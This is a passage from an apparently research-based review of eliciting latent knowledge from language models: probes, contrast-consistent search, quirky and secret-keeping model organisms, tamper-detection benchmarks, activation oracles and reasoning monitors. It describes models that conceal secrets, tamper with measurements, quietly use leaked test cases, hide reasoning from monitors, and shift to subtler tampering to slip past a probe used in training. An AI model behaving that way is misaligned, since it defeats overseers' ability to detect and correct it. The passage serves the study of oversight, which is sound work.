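The discussion of the posts shows why explanations are hard to find, using the example of a language model that has learned that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Analysing the network can't show why this is true of its training text, so an explanation has to take some facts like this as given. Choosing those facts by hand would be infeasible, but the hope is that a training process could learn to choose them, much as gradient descent already does when it trains the model.

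Hilton's team tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models of one to four layers. Methods that used the network's internals were more accurate than plain sampling, but the best methods that treated it as a black box did better still. ARC then turned to simpler networks with random weights. By 2026 it had an algorithm that estimates their average output more efficiently than sampling does. The algorithm calculates statistics such as the mean and variance for each layer from those of the layer before. ARC has also announced a public contest to improve on its methods.

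Random networks haven't learned anything, so success with them doesn't show that ARC can explain the structure that training creates. The ARC researcher acknowledges that his colleagues don't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of that kind, and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he presents its work as a backup in case existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which he gives a 20–30% chance. The plan assumes that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which he gives a less than even chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach is going to fail, he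 thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

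## Can a model's knowledge be read from its internal states?

ARC is trying to explain everything that a network computes. Other researchers have tried a less demanding approach. They train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations and predicts a property such as whether a statement is true. If the probe is reliable, an overseer can use its predictions instead of relying on the model's answers.

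EleutherAI, a research group, explains on its project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* why a model's answers may not be reliable enough on their own. Language models are first trained to predict text, and people often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text isn't always true.

### What activations add

The impossibility theorem covers only feedback on a model's answers, and an honest agent and an evaluation simulator can give the same answers. Their computations must still differ somewhere, because the honest agent works out whether a program is sound while the simulator predicts what the engineer will say about it. A method that examines the computation could therefore tell them apart.

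A probe trained on human labels is not guaranteed to read what the model knows. If developers train a probe on 10,000 programs that an engineer has labelled correctly, the model may represent both "this program is sound" and "the engineer would call this program sound". The two agree on every training example, so the probe may learn to read either one. This is the same problem as the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, applied to what the probe reads.

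A small probe may also miss knowledge that the network stores in a complicated form. A larger probe could read more, but it might compute a new answer from the activations instead of reporting the model's. If there is an ontology mismatch, the activations may contain nothing that corresponds to the question.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without using any labels. Collin Burns, the first author, was also first author of the later weak-to-strong experiments. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

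1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both.
3. Subtract the average "yes" activations from each "yes" version and the average "no" activations from each "no" version, so that the words themselves stand out less.
4. Train a probe to turn the activations into probabilities *p⁺* and *p⁻* that the two statements are true.

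The training lowers the average over all questions of

(*p⁺* + *p⁻* − 1)² + min(*p⁺*, *p⁻*)².

The first term is the square of the difference between one and the sum of the two probabilities. The second is the square of the smaller probability, which penalises uncertain answers. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the sum is too high by 0.1, and the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is right but the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Both terms are necessary. Without the first, a probe could get a perfect score by giving every statement a probability of zero.

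To answer a question, the probe averages *p⁺* and 1 − *p⁻*, which gives 0.85 in the first case. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since a perfect probe and its opposite both have a loss of zero. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate, though they also describe a way to choose without labels.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten existing sets of questions with answer keys, covering subjects such as the sentiment of film reviews and common sense. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment to make them choose each option equally often. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

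The researchers also put wrongly answered questions before the real one to prompt the models to answer wrongly too. Most models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. On the same questions, the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a model's activations can contain a right answer when its output is wrong.

### Features that satisfy the same conditions

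Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could assign 1 to the "yes" version of a question and 0 to the "no" version if the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse if it has an odd number. Its loss would be zero on every question. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found the truth.

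The theorem shows that such probes exist but does not show that training finds them. To test what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews labelled by sentiment and added the word "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at classifying sentiment. Many CCS probes instead identified the added word every time.

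In a more realistic test, each prompt included an opinion of the review, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another test, Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers about companies and were mostly right about everything else. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

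*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the difficulty to which differences are most prominent in the activations. Step 3 removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, the words "yes" and "no". CCS assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, but it may be something else. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made much the same predictions as a standard technique that looks for the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. The consistency requirement, which was the rationale for CCS, therefore seems to have had little effect on its predictions.

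Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model has so few features that behave like truth that researchers could list them all and pick the right one. A model that predicts text from the internet needs to represent what many different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. They concede that their probes, which didn't read the sentiment, may not have read Alice's beliefs either. A probe could get the same results by detecting whether the word "positive" appears in both her opinion and the proposed answer.

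Probes trained on correct labels did well in all these experiments. But those labels record what people know, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody has a well-defined procedure for determining what a model knows.

### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

To test probes on a model whose output is wrong, researchers need a model that has the right answer but reliably gives a different one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 such models, using eight base models and 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular mistake when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. The researchers knew both the correct answers and Bob's answers because they had built the questions from sums, facts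 about cities and other material with known answers, and had written Bob's rules themselves.

The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions, then tested them on Bob's. On Alice's questions the model's output matches the truth, so a probe could learn to track either one. On Bob's questions, probes on the middle layers mostly still tracked the truth. Probes on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer instead, presumably because those layers prepare the output.

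The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. A stricter test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. On those questions, a probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53, and a probe trained on correct labels, reading the model on Alice's questions, scored 0.87. The best probe trained on easy questions scored 0.79, which closes 75% of the gap between those two scores.

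An overseer has to choose which layer to read without knowing the answers to Bob's questions, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. CCS was less sensitive to this choice and rarely switched to Bob's answers, but it recovered only 54% of the gap in the strict test. The method was supposed to benefit from unlabelled hard questions, but training it on all the questions, including Bob's, lowered the figure to 15%. A mechanistic anomaly detector could usually tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's without any examples of Bob's errors.

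These results are encouraging for an overseer who can label only easy cases, but the task was easier with these models than it might be with others. Each model had been trained to answer correctly for Alice, which may have kept the right answer easy to find. Bob's mistakes followed simple rules, and a single name triggered them. How a model learns its quirk also matters. In the strict test, the best probe recovered 76% of the gap when the researchers adjusted only a small number of added parameters, and 69% when they retrained the whole network, leaving out the largest model.

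### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the SmartVault problem. Each of its examples has several measurements of an outcome. The measurements always match the outcome in a trusted set of examples, but in an untrusted set, tampering sometimes makes all the measurements positive when the outcome is bad. The aim is to find those cases without any correct labels for the untrusted set.

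One of the four datasets consists of short programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a list that initially contains a diamond. The three measurements are the greatest shine of any item in the list, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the list's printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector has already altered the program so that the shine and description measurements come out positive whatever the list contains.

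| Dataset | Measurements | How the researchers set the true answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed description | They ran the program and checked whether the diamond was still there | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI told to earn a profit | GPT-4's predictions of what three audits would find | GPT-4's answer to whether the money was really in the account | Three techniques beat the baselines but were far from perfect |
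| Texts rewritten by a model | GPT-4's answers about three features of the new text | GPT-4's answer about a condition that triggers the changes | The best technique beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Short programs written to a description | Results of five to ten tests | Comparison with reference solutions, many of them written by GPT-4 | No technique closed much of the gap |

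The ceiling is the performance of a classifier trained on the true answers. According to the paper's summary table, the techniques came close to this ceiling on the diamond dataset, but according to its text they did not. For the stories and the rewritten texts, the "true" answers are GPT-4's judgements, so those tests measure whether a technique can recover these judgements where they differ from the measurements.

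The technique that did best on the stories and the rewritten texts uses cases in which the measurements disagree. If the shine and hardness are right but the description isn't, somebody has probably tried to tamper and failed. A probe can learn what such cases look like inside the model and then search for the same signs where every measurement is positive. This works only if tampering sometimes fails, because a system that fooled every measurement at every attempt would leave no such examples to learn from.

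### Secrets that researchers planted

In these two testbeds the models gave wrong answers or predicted misleading measurements, but they didn't actively conceal anything. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- **Taboo** gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never states it.
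- **User Gender** gives advice suited to a man or a woman and denies knowing which the user is.
- **Secret Side Constraint** follows an encoded instruction in the prompt and refuses to reveal it.

The researchers knew the secrets because they had chosen them. They also checked that the models had learned them, for instance by asking Taboo to hint at any word and seeing whether the hints were always for the same one.

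A smaller model then acted as the auditor and had to guess each secret. It did best when the researchers wrote the start of the audited model's reply, with words such as "My secret is:", and let that model continue. They also had the audited model write the user's side of the conversation. With such methods, which don't involve activations, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on User Gender and Secret Side Constraint.

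Methods that read activations also helped, but less. One of them, the logit lens, converts the activations of a middle layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. When an auditor asks for the secret directly, the model can refuse without working it out, which may leave little in its activations to find. The same methods gave almost no help when the researchers applied them to models that had not learned the secrets, which shows that they were detecting something the other models had learned.

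An earlier version of the experiment made the methods look better than they were. The Taboo and User Gender models had been trained on little except their secrets, which left traces in their activations whatever the conversation was about. Once the researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, every method struggled to recover the Taboo model's secret word through direct questioning. A secret that a model picks up during ordinary training might be even harder to find.

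### Asking another model about the activations

A probe answers one question, and someone has to train it for that question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in words. Their "oracle" starts as a copy of the model it will examine. To insert an activation *v* at some point in the question, the researchers replace the oracle's own activation *h* there with

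*h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖.

This adds the direction of *v*, scaled to the size of *h*, so that unusually large or small activations don't upset the oracle.

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. The tasks were to state the instructions the other model had received, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or supply the words just before or after the activations. The researchers then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets, including the three kinds built by Cywiński and colleagues. On Taboo, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On Secret Side Constraint, it scored 59% against 52%. It matched or beat the best methods that don't use activations on two of the three tasks.

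An oracle could do well on easier tests by reconstructing the text the other model had read. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people and gave each oracle the activations from a prompt that contained only a name. The oracles for three open models identified facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly, so their oracles failed to recover most of what the models had learned.

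An activation oracle is close to what ARC called a reporter, so ARC's worry also applies to it: it may give plausible answers instead of the model's own. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and give an answer even when they have little information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, have since worked on oracles that read several layers at once and on estimating uncertainty by comparing repeated answers.

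### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a tool called the Jacobian lens to find a set of internal representations that a model can put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how much each activation affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. This picks out concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it mentions them. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place these representations in a band of intermediate layers.

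Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares language models with a theory of the human brain in which a small part of mental activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning and the rest runs automatically. It gives the example of a reader who can describe an image that comes to mind but doesn't notice their brain adjusting their posture.

The lens estimates how an activation affects the model's output, so researchers can test the estimate without an answer key by changing the activation and checking how the output changes. Such a test shows that the model is ready to report a concept, but not that it takes the concept to be true, since a model about to tell a convincing lie must also have the lie ready.

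For ELK, the processing that the lens cannot reach may matter more. If a model has to reason deliberately about how to hide a theft, the lens might detect the relevant concepts. But knowledge like that in ARC's AlphaFold example might never enter the part of the processing that the model can report.

### Test models that give up too easily

A planted secret gives researchers a known answer, but it tests a method only if the secret is hard to get out. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published in October, propose three criteria for a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it:

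- **Selectivity:** it withholds an answer only when the overseer would be unlikely to find that answer unaided.
- **Robustness:** it goes on withholding when people try to draw the answer out.
- **Retention:** it still has the knowledge, so a failed attempt isn't just a sign that training destroyed it.

Their task is to find security holes in code, and the true answers come from existing collections of labelled examples. They found that knowledge was too easy to elicit from earlier kinds of model organism for these to be a strong test, since some revealed it after a few rounds of prompting and others after a little further training on unrelated text. If almost any method works on a model, a new method's success there is weak evidence that it would work on a more capable system. They built a model whose knowledge is harder to elicit, but leave open whether methods that read activations would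 work on it.

Cywiński and colleagues' results raise the same doubt. Two of their three kinds of model revealed their secrets when someone typed the first words of the confession. The researchers acknowledge that a person might also have uncovered the secrets by talking to the models for longer. Taboo is the more informative case because direct questioning did not reveal its secret, and even the oracle was wrong about four times out of five.

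### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is also evidence of what a model knows, and it is much easier to read than activations. Under Finke and colleagues' third criterion, a model has kept its knowledge if the right answer appears in its reasoning, which the overseer in their test doesn't see. An overseer who could read the reasoning would immediately see that the model knew the right answer.

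A model can also act on information without mentioning it. Cywiński and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models used leaked test cases for programming problems without disclosing it. Finke and colleagues expect that future models will be able to do the relevant reasoning internally and so evade anyone who monitors what they write. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

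Whether the impossibility theorem applies to written reasoning depends on how developers use it. If they reward only the final answer, the reasoning is additional evidence about how the model reached it, though training on answers may still change how the model reasons. If they also reward reasoning that looks good, the reasoning becomes another output for the overseer to judge, and an evaluation simulator could write whatever the overseer would approve. METR's warning about faults that training has taught a model to hide applies here too, because it is easier for a model to leave out a sentence about cheating than to stop cheating.

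Activations have an advantage over a model's stated reasoning as evidence of what it knows. The model can freely leave a fact out of its reasoning, but if it uses the fact to choose an action, some part of the network has to carry that information.

### Training against a probe

Developers could use a good probe in training and lower the reward whenever it detects tampering. The model can then avoid the penalty either by no longer tampering or by tampering in a way the probe doesn't detect, and the penalty doesn't favor one over the other.

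Suppose a model tampers with its tests in 10% of attempts, half the time by editing the test files and half the time by a subtler method. A probe catches 95% of the edits and 20% of the subtler cases, so it raises an alarm in 5.75% of all attempts. If training then penalizes the model for setting off alarms, and the model switches entirely to the subtler method, it still tampers in 10% of attempts, but alarms fall to 2%, which would look to the developers like a large improvement.

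Training could also change the activations without changing the behaviour. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and gradient descent can push that sum below the threshold while the rest of the network keeps using the same information in another form. Mallen and colleagues found that even some probes with random weights separated true from false fairly well, which suggests that a network often holds the information in many places. Suppressing it only where the probe measures it might therefore have little effect on the model.

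Developers could train a new probe after each update, but they would need new examples in which they know whether the model tampered, because the old ones may no longer resemble what it does. They could also keep the probe out of training and use it only to inspect finished models. This is safer, unless they keep discarding models that fail until one passes. If each of ten flawed models has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

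Model organisms are well suited to testing how quickly a probe loses its value under this pressure, because researchers know what the model withholds. They could penalise the model whenever one probe flags withholding, check with fresh probes whether the information is still there, and see whether the model stops withholding it before the first probe stops raising flags.
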